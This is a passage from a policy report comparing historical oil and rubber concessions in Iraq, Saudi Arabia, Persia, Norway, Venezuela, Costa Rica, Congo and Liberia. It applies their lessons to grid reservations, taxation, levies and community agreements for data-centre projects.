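| Country | 1960, million barrels a day | 1970, million barrels a day | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 0.97 | 1.55 | 60% |
| Kuwait | 1.70 | 2.99 | 76% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.31 | 3.80 | 190% |
| Iran | 1.07 | 3.83 | 258% |

Iraq's share of the four countries' output fell from 19 to 13 per cent. If it had kept its share, it would have produced about 2.3 million barrels a day in 1970, about 50 per cent more than it did. The law did not cause all of this gap, since the owners had held Iraq back before 1961 and Syria closed the main export pipeline for several months in 1966–67. But the dispute gave the owners another reason to expand elsewhere. Libya, which had divided its land among many companies, was producing 3.3 million barrels a day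 by 1970. When asked whether there was room for Libya's oil, an oil executive quoted by Blair answered, "Of course, with Iraq down." The company also denied Iraq the better royalty terms that other exporters won in the mid-1960s, according to an American government memorandum in *Documents on Iran and Iraq, 1969–1972*.

Iraq also struggled to put the recovered land to use. In 1964 the State Department urged about ten American oil companies to stay away while Iraq Petroleum was negotiating. Iraq set up a national oil company that year, but it lacked experience. According to the Library of Congress's Country Studies, North Rumaila started producing only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had supplied more than $500 million in aid tied to Soviet equipment and technicians. Iraq nationalised Iraq Petroleum's main remaining fields that year. In the 1973 settlement the company paid Iraq nearly $350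 million and received crude worth over $300 million.

A State Department lawyer judged the company's legal position weak. Iraq had taken mineral rights, not working property, so the company could claim at most a breach of contract. A tribunal might also find that the company had run the concession for its owners' worldwide interests. Still, Iraq's title to the recovered land was disputed, which kept investors away. If the original contract had required the company to return unworked land on fixed dates, Iraq could have offered it to others without that dispute.

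### The 1933 Saudi concession

Socal's contract with Saudi Arabia gave the government somewhat more protection. In 1938 the Foreign Office pieced together the English version in the British Library's *Coll 6/48 'Oil'*, because the Saudi government had never officially supplied it. Socal received the exclusive right for 60 years to find, produce and export oil in all of eastern Saudi Arabia as far west as the edge of the Dahana, a long belt of sand. *A King and a Concession* (Lunde, 1984) gives the area as 371,263 square miles, considerably larger than France.

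Socal also received a preference right, meaning first claim on a concession, over the land further west as far as the sedimentary rock extended. Oil forms in sedimentary rock, so this covered most of the remaining land in the east worth exploring. Socal was to recover its first two loans, totalling £50,000 in gold, from royalties. If the contract ended before it had done so, the government had to repay the balance over four years, and Socal kept its preference right until the balance was repaid.

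The contract set several deadlines:

- Socal had to begin geological field work by the end of September 1933.
- If it had not begun operations connected with drilling within three years of that date, the government could terminate the contract. Ordering equipment and building roads counted as such operations.
- After a commercial discovery, which the contract defined as wells able to produce 2,000 tons a day for 30 days, Socal had to keep at least two drilling rigs at work until it had drilled up the proven area.

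The rule for returning land was much weaker. Within 90 days of starting to drill, and from time to time afterwards, Socal had to give up any land it had decided not to explore or use. The contract set no minimum, so Socal alone decided how much to return. It could also still run transport and communication lines across the land it gave up.

Saudi output grew quickly all the same, partly because Socal was short of good prospects, having drilled more than 30 dry wells in places as far apart as Alaska and the Philippines. Lunde, writing in Aramco's own magazine, says that Iraq Petroleum's representatives seemed more interested in exploring than in producing, which counted against them with a government that wanted quick development. A host that has to grant a large area therefore needs to know what else the bidder owns. Returned land can also be valuable, as the king showed in 1949 when he made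 a deal with Getty for land that Aramco had given up.

### Norway's small blocks

In 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum offered Norway $160,000 a month for rights to its part of the North Sea. Officials saw this as an attempt to gain exclusive control and refused. Norway instead divided the seabed into blocks of roughly 500 square kilometres. In its first licensing round, in 1965, it awarded 22 licences covering 78 blocks to several groups of companies. Socal's Saudi area would have made about 1,900 blocks of that size.

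The ministry invited applications for particular blocks and compared the companies' technical skills, finances and proposed work programmes, which listed the surveys and wells they promised to complete, rather than simply selling to the highest bidder. A licence initially ran for six years. A company that had done the promised work could then keep part of the area for several decades but had to return the rest, which the state could offer again using the drilling results. Many recent licences also have a "drill or drop" date, by which the company must commit to a well or give up the licence.

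Norway created a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972, and from 1973 it took at least half of each new licence. The foreign partners paid Statoil's share of the exploration costs, so the state could gain from a discovery without risking much money on dry wells. The partnership also gave Norwegian engineers experience they would need to run fields themselves.

Small blocks worked in Norway because several companies wanted them, and their interest grew after Phillips found the large Ekofisk field in 1969. Norway was also prosperous enough to wait, whereas the Saudi king needed gold within weeks. Norwegian officials had issued time-limited licences for hydropower since the early twentieth century. In 1972 the country set up a petroleum directorate, whose geologists and engineers received the companies' data and could check the wells drilled against the work programme. Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi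 geologist who had worked for Iraq Petroleum's group before moving to Norway in 1968, helped design this system.

A government without such staff can still use fixed rules. An exploration contract in Egypt's Official Gazette (2021) requires the company to return a quarter of a new exploration area after three years, except for any land it has already converted for development. An official can enforce this with only a map and a calendar, but would need a geologist to judge whether a well was a serious attempt.

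### Reserving power for data centres

The scarce resource for a data centre is often a grid connection. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) describes the suspension of a large Kenyan project as a sign that developers' plans exceed what African grids can supply. In the United States, developers wait two to three years for power in parts of the Mountain West and the New York area, and eight to ten years in the Pacific Northwest, according to property-industry figures in atNorth's *Nordic blueprint for building AI infrastructure at scale*.

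A developer normally asks the grid company to reserve capacity until its site is ready. If reserving costs little and the grid company handles requests in order of arrival, a developer can apply at several sites and build at one, or sell a site for more because it comes with power. Serious projects then wait behind speculative ones. As with Iraq Petroleum's unworked land, nobody else can use the reserved megawatts.

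Grid companies can demand evidence that a project is mature, such as land, permits and finance, before reserving capacity for it. They can also charge a fee that the developer forfeits if it gives up. Under a "use it or lose it" rule, capacity that the developer has not used by a set date goes back to the queue. Grid companies can also phase the connection, committing each new block of power only once the customer is using the last one.

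In June 2026, when Denmark was planning to give data centres lower priority for grid capacity, Norway's energy minister rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first (Solberg, 2026, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*). In August, Norway's digitalisation minister refused to create a separate licence for data centres, arguing that it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment (Tu.no, 2026, *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*).

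On 9 November Norway's grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving capacity for new data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest. The pause also covers pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, the top level of the network, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) reports requests for another 18,000 megawatts on top of the capacity already reserved or in the queue. That is more than two thirds of Norway's record demand of roughly 25,000 megawatts. In the same week the government moved towards licensing data centres, which News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026) suggests could also help it pass its budget.

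On 3 December, five parties with a combined majority in parliament presented a compromise. *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans* (Teige, 2026) reports that Statnett and the local grid companies are to remove unrealistic projects from the queue regularly. The government is to study a permit system and a fee on large unused reservations, which developers would lose if they dropped their projects. Data centres with technical approval can still connect during the pause. Parliament has scheduled the matter for 11 December.

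The business federation NHO thinks a licence is unnecessary. Its director of industrial policy argues that maturity requirements and a queue fee could clear the queue in months, while a licensing system would take years (Strandskog 2026, *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå*). He is probably right about speculative requests, since a forfeitable fee discourages people who don't intend to build. But it would not discourage a wealthy company that does intend to build. If serious projects alone exceed what the grid can carry, someone has to choose among them, and a licence lets the government do so openly.

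Ireland restricted new data centres around Dublin from 2022 and lifted the restriction in December 2025, with strict rules on on-site generation and renewable energy, according to atNorth, which builds data centres. Developers can now build there, but they pay more of the cost of supplying the power.

### Why investors want long terms

An investor has good reasons to ask for more time than these rules suggest. Lenders want the contract to outlast the loan, and a longer contract spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment over more years. Suppose a company spends $100 million on them and needs a 10 per cent return. To recover its money by the end of the contract, it has to earn the following amount each year after running costs.

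| Length of contract | Needed each year |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $26.4 million |
| 10 years | $16.3 million |
| 20 years | $11.7 million |
| 30 years | $10.6 million |
| 60 years | $10.0 million |

Extending a contract from five to 20 years more than halves the yearly cost, which leaves room for lower prices or higher taxes. Extending it from 30 to 60 years saves only about 5 per cent, and most buildings and transformers would need major renewal by then. A host can therefore agree to 20 or 30 years without much regret, but should ask for something substantial in return for 60. The chips wear out much sooner, so they don't justify a long contract.

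Companies also want room to grow, and one that builds for a large AI customer may not come if it is guaranteed only a small first stage. Oil companies had a similar argument for a large area, because the company paid for the well and a discovery would raise the value of neighboring land. A host can meet this concern by granting a first claim on later capacity, provided the claim expires. Socal's preference right could outlast its contract, so it is a poor model for a host.

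### A schedule that releases power in stages

For example, a company that wants 300 megawatts could pay a deposit for the first 50 at signing and get a first claim on the other 250. A host would adjust these illustrative numbers to its own grid.

| Time after signing | What the company must have done | Power it may then use | If it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Secured land, permits, finance and a customer for the first stage | None yet, but the grid company starts work on the connection | The reservation ends and the company loses its deposit |
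| 30 months | Finished the first building and installed its equipment | 50 megawatts | After six months' grace, it keeps only the capacity it has equipped |
| 42 months | Used at least 35 megawatts on average for six months | 150 megawatts | It keeps what it uses, and its first claim on the rest ends |
| 66 months | Used at least 105 megawatts on average for six months | 300 megawatts | The same |
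| Every two years after that | Used its capacity | Its highest use in those two years, plus a small margin | The excess returns to the queue |

If the company stalls after the first stage and never draws more than 30 megawatts, the host can offer the other 270 to someone else at month 42. If the host had reserved all 300 for a 30-year contract, the 270 could have stayed idle for decades, or the company could have resold them.

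The milestones from month 42 onwards measure electricity use because it is expensive to fake. Running machines for no purpose at 35 megawatts for six months would cost about $9 million at $60 a megawatt-hour, whereas the shallow holes Iraq Petroleum drilled in Syria were cheap. The test every two years matters because of the chip replacements discussed earlier. A company that lets old chips stop running without ordering new ones loses the capacity, so it cannot keep the connection while bargaining for better terms.

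The company needs protection as well. If the grid operator delivers the connection late, all the company's deadlines should be extended by the same amount. At Loughton, a rule that took away Nscale's reservation for failing to build would have punished it for the grid operator's delay.

Stages can also raise costs, because one large substation is usually cheaper than three small ones. The host can build the large one if the company pays for the extra capacity at the start and gets a refund when other customers connect. The contract then has to let those customers use the substation. Otherwise the company could return its unused megawatts and still control the only equipment that could deliver them to anyone else.

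## Setting what the company pays, and checking that it pays

A contract that limits what a company may hold must also set what the company pays. Most concessions used one or more of four charges. These respond differently to changes in the resource's price, and some require the state to know far more about the company's business than others do.

| Charge | What the state has to check | If the product's price falls | If the price rises |
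|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profit, fixed by contract | Sales, deductions, and the prices at which parts of the company sell to each other | Payment falls faster than the price and may reach zero | Payment rises faster than the price |
| Royalty per unit | The quantity | Payment holds while output does | Payment stays the same |
| Income tax | The same accounts, under the state's own law | As for a share of profit | As for a share of profit |
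| Ownership stake | The accounts and the board's decisions | Dividends may stop | Dividends rise if the board decides to pay them |

Suppose a ton of oil sells for 20 shillings and costs 15 to produce and deliver. A 16 per cent share of the profit brings the state 0.8 shillings. If the price falls by a fifth, to 16 shillings, the profit drops from five shillings to one, so the state loses four fifths of its income. A royalty of 0.8 shillings a ton would bring in the same amount at both prices.

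### Persia's share of net profits

D'Arcy's contract gave Persia 16 per cent of the annual net profits of any company formed to work the concession, but it did not define net profits. This mattered little until the oil began to sell. By then the Anglo-Persian Oil Company was building refineries abroad and running parts of its business through subsidiaries, so the owners could argue over which companies' profits counted and which costs to deduct first. In a statement of its case to the League of Nations, the British government later admitted that the phrase "net profits" was "open to various interpretations" (Qatar Digital Library, *F 80 File 82/34 I APOC Concession*).

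Persia had little power to check the accounts. Under Article 11 of the contract, as reproduced by Milestone Documents, its commissioner could set up supervision only with the company's agreement.

In February 1915 armed men cut the company's pipelines. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*, the company put the damage at £614,000, blamed Persia and withheld its payments. The Persian government replied that the pipeline supplied the British fleet and that one of the warring powers had instigated the attack. Persia offered arbitration, but the company refused.

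Persia then hired a British accountant, William McLintock, to examine the books. According to the summary of his report in Persia's own statement to the League, also in Qatar Digital Library, he put the real loss at about £20,000 and found that repairs had taken so long chiefly because the British military had requisitioned the company's ships. He also found that the company had deducted too much for depreciation, had deducted considerable sums for interest, and had subtracted income tax before working out Persia's 16 per cent.

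The British government had held a majority of the company's shares since 1914 and could appoint two directors with a veto over its acts. The navy bought its fuel from the company under a 30-year contract at well below the usual price. Each pound the navy saved took a pound off the company's profit and about three shillings off Persia's share. Companies do the same today when they sell cheaply to an affiliate in another country, a problem tax officials call transfer pricing.

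### The settlement of 1920

In August 1920 Persia appointed its financial adviser, Sydney Armitage-Smith, to settle these disputes. He was also a British Treasury official on loan. That December he signed an agreement under which the company dropped its pipeline claim and paid £1 million for everything it owed up to March 1919. In return, the agreement limited Persia's 16 per cent to profits from Persian oil and allowed deductions for subsidiaries. A London accountant chosen by the president of the English accountants' institute, rather than arbitrators in Tehran, would decide disputes over the calculation.

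The company had a reasonable argument on the main point, since it is hard to see why Persia should earn money on oil that came from somewhere else. But the wording of the contract favoured Persia. In a 1921 letter, now in the Qatar Digital Library, Persia's London solicitors advised that the state was entitled to 16 per cent of the profits of both the parent company and every subsidiary formed to work the concession. This reading would have counted some profit twice. The solicitors suspected that Armitage-Smith had given way because the company threatened to dispose of its subsidiaries. They thought this would be harder than he supposed, because hundreds of outside shareholders owned part of the company. They also doubted that he had authority to change the concession, and told Persia to repudiate his agreement quickly if it meant to.

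Persia kept the £1 million but never clearly accepted or rejected the rest of the agreement. The prime minister did not submit the agreement to the Majlis, Persia's parliament, because he feared that members would reject it. The company still treated the agreement as binding.

### The collapse of 1931 and the payment per ton

The payments that followed rose and fell sharply.

| Period | Paid to Persia |
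|---|---|
| Year to March 1924 | £411,000 |
| Year to March 1925 | £831,000 |
| Year to March 1926 | £1,054,000 |
| Year to March 1927 | £1,400,000 |
| Year to March 1928 | £502,000 |
| April to December 1928 | £529,000 |
| 1929 | £1,437,000 |
| 1930 | £1,288,000 |
| 1931 | £307,000 |

In June 1932 the company reported that Persia's royalty for 1931 was 76 per cent lower than the year before. It blamed the Depression and said it had warned the ministers. For the same period it paid nearly £1 million in British income tax, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica. The shah and his advisers already suspected the company of using payments to and from its subsidiaries to reduce Persia's share, according to the same encyclopaedia.

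By then the two sides had initialled a new formula for calculating the payment. The Persian government found the text hard to follow, asked for "more comprehensible language" and invited the company's experts to Tehran to explain it. According to the British statement in Qatar Digital Library, the company replied that its lawyers and accountants could not travel and that the Persians should come to London. The British government maintained that Persia had always been free to examine the figures, but according to a speech in Qatar Digital Library, Persia had no right to supervise the accounts. Even if Persia could examine the figures, this was of little use when its officials could not follow the accounts and had to travel to London to ask about them.

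Persia refused the 1931 payment and in November 1932 cancelled the concession. Britain took the matter to the League, and in 1933 the two sides agreed on a new contract, whose text is in Qatar Digital Library. Its main payments were:

- four shillings for each ton sold in Persia or exported
- 20 per cent of whatever the company distributed to its ordinary shareholders above £671,250 a year
- in place of Persian taxes, a further nine pence a ton on the first six million tons and six pence on the rest, rising after 15 years

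The first two payments had to total at least £750,000 a year, and the payment in place of tax at least £225,000. Together, these minimums were more than three times what Persia had received for 1931. Once gold passed £6 an ounce, the tonnage payments also rose in proportion to its price, which protected Persia if the pound lost value. The company recalculated the payments for 1931 and 1932 on the new terms and paid another £1 million to settle old claims, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 28/67 'Persia. Annual Reports, 1932–'*.

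Persia also gained the right to check the tonnage returns, which an official can do from shipping records. The company produced 7,087,000 tons in 1933, which at four shillings a ton, plus the payment in place of tax, comes to £1.67 million. Encyclopaedia Iranica gives the actual payment as £1,785,000, and the gold adjustment may explain most of the difference. The definition of a ton still left room for dispute. Until it gave way in 1936, the company calculated the royalty on the British ton, which is 1.6 per cent heavier than the metric one.

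In exchange for this certainty, Persia agreed to a concession that ran until 1993, 32 years after D'Arcy's would have ended, and let the company choose which 100,000 square miles to keep. The payment per ton also did not change with the price of oil. In 1949 the company agreed to raise the payment to six shillings, but by then many deputies wanted a share of the industry, and Iran nationalised it in 1951.

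Between 1912 and 1951 Iran received £118 million on 338 million tons of oil, or about seven shillings a ton. Encyclopaedia Iranica puts the British government's income at £49 million in dividends and £175 million in tax, nearly twice what Iran received. *Anglo-Persian Oil*, a December 1932 newspaper report on Papers Past, gives the British government's dividends and interest up to then as £9,977,344, almost as much as the £11,265,000 in royalties that Persia had received by the end of 1931. An ownership stake can pay very well, but Britain also had a majority of the shares and two directors with vetoes. Persia's £20,000 of shares in D'Arcy's first company gave it far less control.

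### The 50/50 split and the American taxpayer

Venezuela found a rule that was simpler to defend in public, an equal split of oil profits between the state and the companies. Its 1943 oil law raised royalties and brought the companies under the general income tax, in exchange for new 40-year concessions. The government of 1945–48 then pressed for half the profits, which it presented as a way to "sow the oil", meaning to invest oil income in the rest of the economy. *“Siembra del petroleo” during the three years government of Acción Democrática* (Camacho Rodríguez, 2018) traces this programme through its leaders' speeches. *Exxon and the Rise of Producer Power in Venezuela* reports that the 50/50 split quickly became the norm for the major companies and large producing countries.

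In 1950 Saudi Arabia introduced an income tax that, together with the existing royalty, gave the government half of Aramco's net profit. Time reported that Aramco had made $180 million that year before royalties. The king would receive $90 million instead of the $60 million due under the old royalty of 34 cents a barrel.

Aramco accepted because most of the increase would come out of its American taxes, according to a State Department memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. Under American law, a dollar of royalty was a business cost that reduced taxable profit by a dollar, while a dollar of foreign income tax was a credit that reduced the American tax bill itself by a dollar.

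The table shows this calculation in millions of dollars, based on Time's figures and two assumptions. The first is an American tax rate of 42 per cent, the normal corporate rate in 1950. The second is a depletion allowance (a special deduction for oil producers) that exempts half of Aramco's profit after royalties.

| | Royalty only | Royalty and Saudi income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before any payment | 180 | 180 |
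| Royalty to Saudi Arabia | 60 | 60 |
| Income tax to Saudi Arabia | 0 | 30 |
| American tax before the credit | 25 | 25 |
| American tax after the credit | 25 | 0 |
| Left for Aramco | 95 | 90 |

On these assumptions, the American treasury bore $25 million of the extra $30 million and Aramco about $5 million. This is consistent with a senator's complaint, reported in Time's *The Case of Aramco*, that the company had paid no American corporate income tax the previous year.

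Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to allow this. The Treasury's lawyers apparently thought Aramco was within the law, but its policy staff wanted congressional leaders to approve the arrangement first. The State Department feared that ending the credit would endanger American concessions abroad, according to another document published by the Office of the Historian. The legal question, which Ross also raises in *Federal Income Tax Treatment of United States Oil Corporations*, was whether the Saudi charge was an income tax or a royalty under another name.

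In Persia the company deducted income tax before calculating the host's share. In Saudi Arabia the home state gave up its own tax so that the host could collect one. A negotiator should therefore ask how the investor's home state treats each charge, because a payment that earns a tax credit may cost the company far less than a fee of the same size.

A 50/50 split still required someone to measure the profit. Aramco sold oil to its parent companies, so a low selling price would have reduced the profit to be split and left the difference with them. Middle Eastern governments later calculated the tax on a posted price, a published list price that applied regardless of what the parent companies paid each other.

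### What the surrounding districts received

Even when the national government collects company payments well, the money may never reach the people who live next to the investment. Two studies compare places on either side of old concession boundaries and reach opposite results.

*Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, by Esteban Méndez and Diana Van Patten, studies the land United Fruit held in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. Along part of the boundary, the land was much the same on both sides, so differences between neighbours there probably come from the company. In the 1973 census, households inside the boundary were 26 per cent less likely to be poor than those just outside. About a third of that gap remained three decades later.

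Company documents show that United Fruit worried about attracting and keeping workers, who could find other jobs. It therefore built housing, schools and hospitals on its plantations. In Méndez and Van Patten's model of the economy, the company raised overall welfare by 2.9 per cent, but would have lowered it by about 6 per cent if workers had been half as willing or able to move.

Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* examines two rubber concessions in the north of the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. The companies used violence to make villagers collect rubber and relied on local chiefs to enforce their demands. People living inside the former concessions today are less educated, poorer and less healthy than people just outside. Lowes and Montero surveyed villages near one boundary and found that chiefs inside it are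 less likely to be elected and provide fewer public services. Residents inside were also more trusting and more willing to share income, perhaps because they had learned to rely on each other.

The most important difference is that Costa Rican banana workers could leave if they were treated badly, which gave United Fruit a reason to spend money on clinics, while Congolese villagers could not refuse to collect rubber. The colonial state also held half the shares of ABIR, one of the rubber companies, so it profited from the rubber. Costa Rica's independence probably mattered too. Neither study measures what the national treasury gained or lost.

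A data centre doesn't coerce the people who live nearby, but it needs few of them as workers. A company that employs a hundred technicians can recruit them with good pay and has little reason to build a hospital. A host that wants local benefits like those in Costa Rica has to write them into the contract.

### Tax breaks and jobs at data centres

Hosts compete for data centres with tax holidays, periods in which a new investor pays little or no tax. According to *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* in Issues in Science and Technology, 38 US states offer tax incentives specifically for data centres. Lawmakers in at least 28 of those states have introduced bills this year to change or tighten the incentives. Some countries promise favourable terms for decades, as Argentina's investment law does.

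Most of the jobs a data centre brings are temporary. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) gives the example of El Paso, Texas, where Meta is to build a $1.5 billion data centre with 1,800 construction workers and 100 permanent employees. The city gave up 80 per cent of the property tax for 35 years. At $15 million of investment per permanent job, the jobs are a poor reason for a large tax break, and the property tax would usually have been worth more.

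Companies argue that they would build elsewhere without tax breaks. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, tested this with a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Such a site in the United States is worth about $10 billion to its owner over its life. Removing typical state tax incentives would cost the owner $338 million, while a one-year delay would cost $543 million. The report advises governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of spending public money on an already profitable industry.

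The model rests on many assumptions, and India is the only one of its ten countries with a low income per head. The effect of a tax also depends on how profitable computing turns out to be. Still, the ranking suggests that a government able to connect a site quickly can charge normal taxes.

A tax holiday may also give the revenue to another government. Home countries that apply the 15 per cent minimum tax agreed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can collect the difference when a host country taxes their companies at a lower rate.

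### Profits that appear somewhere else

A host country can collect very little tax even without a tax holiday. The local company that owns the data center often has no customers of its own. It runs the site for a foreign affiliate, which pays the local company's costs plus a small mark-up, sells the computing, and books the rest of the profit. Tax lawyers call this a cost-plus arrangement.

The companies can fairly argue that the local firm's small, steady profit matches the small risk it takes, since it did not design the chips or write the software and still earns its mark-up if customers disappear. International tax rules accept this reasoning for routine services. But the argument is weakened because the group writes both sides of the contract and can decide which company owns the chips.

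India has proposed to settle the mark-up in advance. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, used her February 2026 budget speech to offer a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. If a related Indian company runs the data centre, officials would accept a profit of 15 per cent on its costs. This would spare both sides years of argument over the accounts, but India would give up any claim to the larger profit abroad.

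### A 100-megawatt example

The figures below are this report's own calculation for a site in a hypothetical host country. They rest on these assumptions:

- The site costs $4 billion, like Armenia's planned installation. Chips and servers make up 80 per cent and last five years. Buildings and power equipment last 20.
- It draws 80 megawatts on average, or about 701,000 megawatt-hours a year, at $75 each. That is the American price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. Other running costs are $50 million a year.
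- The host taxes profit at 20 per cent, after depreciation in equal yearly amounts. The company has no debt.
- Under cost-plus, the local affiliate owns the building and power equipment and earns 8 per cent on its costs. A foreign affiliate owns the chips.
- The levy is $10 per megawatt-hour.

In a normal year, customers pay about $1.04 billion, just enough for the owner to earn a 10 per cent return. In a slump, they pay a quarter less. In a boom, they pay nearly $200 million a month, which is the revenue Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a new site at full capacity.

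| Yearly revenue from customers | Tax from a cost-plus affiliate | Tax on profit at market prices | Levy on electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, $2,400 million | $2.3 million | $323 million | $7 million |
| Normal, $1,040 million | $2.3 million | $52 million | $7 million |
| Slump, $780 million | $2.3 million | $0 | $7 million |

The cost-plus affiliate pays so little tax because it does not own the chips, which keeps its costs to only about $143 million. If it owned them, the same 8 per cent mark-up would produce $12.5 million in tax. Raising the mark-up to India's 15 per cent, without the chips, would produce $4.3 million. A host that agrees to cost-plus should settle who owns the chips before it negotiates the mark-up.

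The $323 million is an upper limit, and no host should budget for it. A company could not keep earning such profits once competitors had built enough capacity, and the chip designers and software engineers abroad have a claim to some of them. The zero in the slump is more realistic, and Persia discovered the same weakness in 1931.

The levy brings in less than a profit tax in a normal year, but it is easier to check because the grid company already reads the meter. The host could raise it, though matching the $52 million would take about $74 a megawatt-hour, which would double the price of electricity. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, doubling the price costs an American site $441 million over its life, less than a one-year delay would. But they assume high revenue. In the normal year used here, a levy of that size would take 5 per cent of revenue. Production costs vary so little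 between countries in Lokshin's model that a slow host could not charge it.

A discount of one cent a kilowatt-hour on electricity would cost the host $7 million a year, three times what it collects from the cost-plus affiliate.

Combining the levy with a profit tax would give the host a dependable minimum and part of any boom. The levy could apply to at least 85 per cent of the reserved power. Ohio has a similar rule, under which large new data centres must pay for that share of their subscribed electricity for up to 12 years whether they use it or not. At this site the levy would bring in at least $7.4 million, even if the machines stood idle. The host could also tax profit calculated from a reference price for chip-hours, much as oil states used posted prices. Cloud companies publish rental prices for common chips, but large customers pay less, so the contract would need a formula for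 the discount.

A charge on revenue needs as careful a definition as Persia's 16 per cent did. Brookings describes an American proposal for data centres to pay at least 0.5 per cent of gross revenue into a local fund. At the example site, a 0.5 per cent charge would raise $5.2 million in a normal year if it applied to what customers pay, but under $0.8 million if it applied to what the local affiliate receives. The levy also needs a clear definition, because a company with its own generators could bypass the grid meter. The contract should require meters on all power entering the site, whatever its source.

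### Local promises and how to enforce them

Payments to a national treasury don't determine what the neighbouring town gets. American towns increasingly negotiate community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises the town specific things. How reliable these promises are depends on what the town can do if the company breaks one.

Cedar Rapids, Iowa, granted a 70 per cent tax exemption for 20 years on condition that the project keeps at least 31 full-time jobs paying at least $26.20 an hour. If the jobs disappear, the city can stop granting the exemption without suing anyone. Thirty-one jobs is a low requirement, so a host that wanted more from this method would have to set a stricter one.

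Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has a written contract that limits water use to 20,000 gallons a day, sets noise limits and creates two community funds of $10 million each. The contract also requires public reporting and a complaints procedure, so residents can discover a breach themselves. The Dalles, Oregon, blacked out the water quantities in its agreements as trade secrets. Officials there said that data centre revenue had held a rise in water rates to 7 per cent instead of 35, but residents could not check the company's side of the agreement.

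HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on 28 October, is Britain's attempt at a national version. It lists tests on electricity costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. It encourages all data centres to meet them and requires "strategic" ones to do so if they want additional government help. A strategic developer also has to agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, committing it to "substantial investment" linked to the project's size.

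The covenant gives no rate for that investment, so each community will have to bargain for its own. Existing planning law still applies, and local authorities can already use it to make developers pay for roads and other services. For a strategic site, the new promises are only as strong as the government's willingness to withhold its help. That willingness may be limited, since the same document says Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Developers who don't need the help lose nothing directly by ignoring the covenant.

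A smaller host could copy the useful part by tying the promise to something the company still wants. The power schedule described earlier would allow this at every stage. A company that has not paid into the local fund or published its water use would not receive its next 100 megawatts. After the last stage, the host would need another way to enforce the promise, such as a deposit it can draw on without going to court.

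## Deciding on loans and purchase guarantees

The charges described so far bring money to the host, but a deal can also oblige the host to pay, even when the company pays for the building. The government may borrow from the investor or from a bank in the investor's home state, or it may sign a purchase guarantee. Either way, it has to pay even if the project earns the state nothing, which hurts most in a year when tax revenue is low. The guarantee is also easy to overlook, because a loan enters the national debt as soon as the state draws it, while a promise to buy may appear in the budget only when each year's bill arrives.

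### Firestone's loan to Liberia

In the early 1920s British colonies grew most of the world's rubber and limited their exports to raise the price. Harvey Firestone needed rubber for his tyres and looked for land outside British control. He chose Liberia, a small republic on the West African coast.

Firestone's rent on his main concession was only 6 cents an acre a year, according to Pearson (2025), in *Executive Order No. 151*. By contrast, he paid $4 an acre, or $6,000 a year, for an existing plantation of 1,500 acres under a 1925 lease that the US State Department later published. The main concession allowed him up to a million acres, nearly a tenth of Liberia's arable land, and the rent on all of it would have been $60,000 a year. Liberia was also to receive 1 per cent of the value of the rubber he shipped, but rubber trees take six or seven years to yield.

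American officials thought 99 years was too long for such terms. In December 1924 they advised Firestone either to shorten the contract or to let the two sides revise its financial terms while it was in force. The final text did neither, and according to Harrison, in *The Secretary of State to Mr. Harvey S. Firestone*, the company's papers indicated that the Liberian government itself had objected to the change.

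After the Liberian legislature had approved the draft concession, Firestone made the whole agreement conditional on a loan, according to *Liberia Past and Present*. He created a subsidiary, the Finance Corporation of America, to lend up to $5 million at 7 per cent over 40 years. Liberia had to use the first proceeds to pay off a 1912 loan, according to the US State Department's *Section IV.—Liberia*.

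The American financial adviser who came with the loan supervised Liberia's customs and taxes, and the national budget needed his approval every year. Liberia's president formally appointed him, although Liberia Past and Present describes him as the American government's choice. Liberia also needed the Finance Corporation's written consent to take a new loan from anyone.

Firestone had reasons for all this. Liberia owed British bankers more than $1 million, and he feared that Britain would use the debt as a pretext to interfere. He was also about to plant trees that would earn nothing for years, in a country whose government might run out of money before the first harvest. But the loan gave him influence over that government in addition to protecting him from it.

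Many Liberians opposed the package, but the legislature approved the loan on 28 January 1926 and the concession two days later, according to the US State Department's *Negotiations concerning the Firestone rubber concessions*. It passed a revised loan agreement that December. By then Firestone had hired as his lawyers in Liberia a former president, Arthur Barclay, and a serving senator, William Tubman, both of whom had argued for the bill.

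### The crisis of 1932

The rent on a full million acres would have covered the interest on only about $860,000 of the loan. Interest on the rest had to come from customs duties and taxes, which the Depression reduced. By December 1932 nearly all of Liberia's revenue was going to the lender, and the government had stopped paying its civil servants, according to a resolution in *Acts Passed by the Legislature, Republic of Liberia*. The government had been asking the Finance Corporation for relief for more than a year without success.

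The resolution suspended interest and repayment from 30 June 1932 until the state's revenue had reached $650,000 in two consecutive years. If Liberia had drawn the full $5 million, interest would have taken more than half of that revenue. The legislature also cut the foreign fiscal staff to three people, who together cost $19,600 a year, and put Liberian officials' salaries ahead of the debt. Any surplus went into a reserve fund for the lender, so Liberia was postponing the debt rather than cancelling it.

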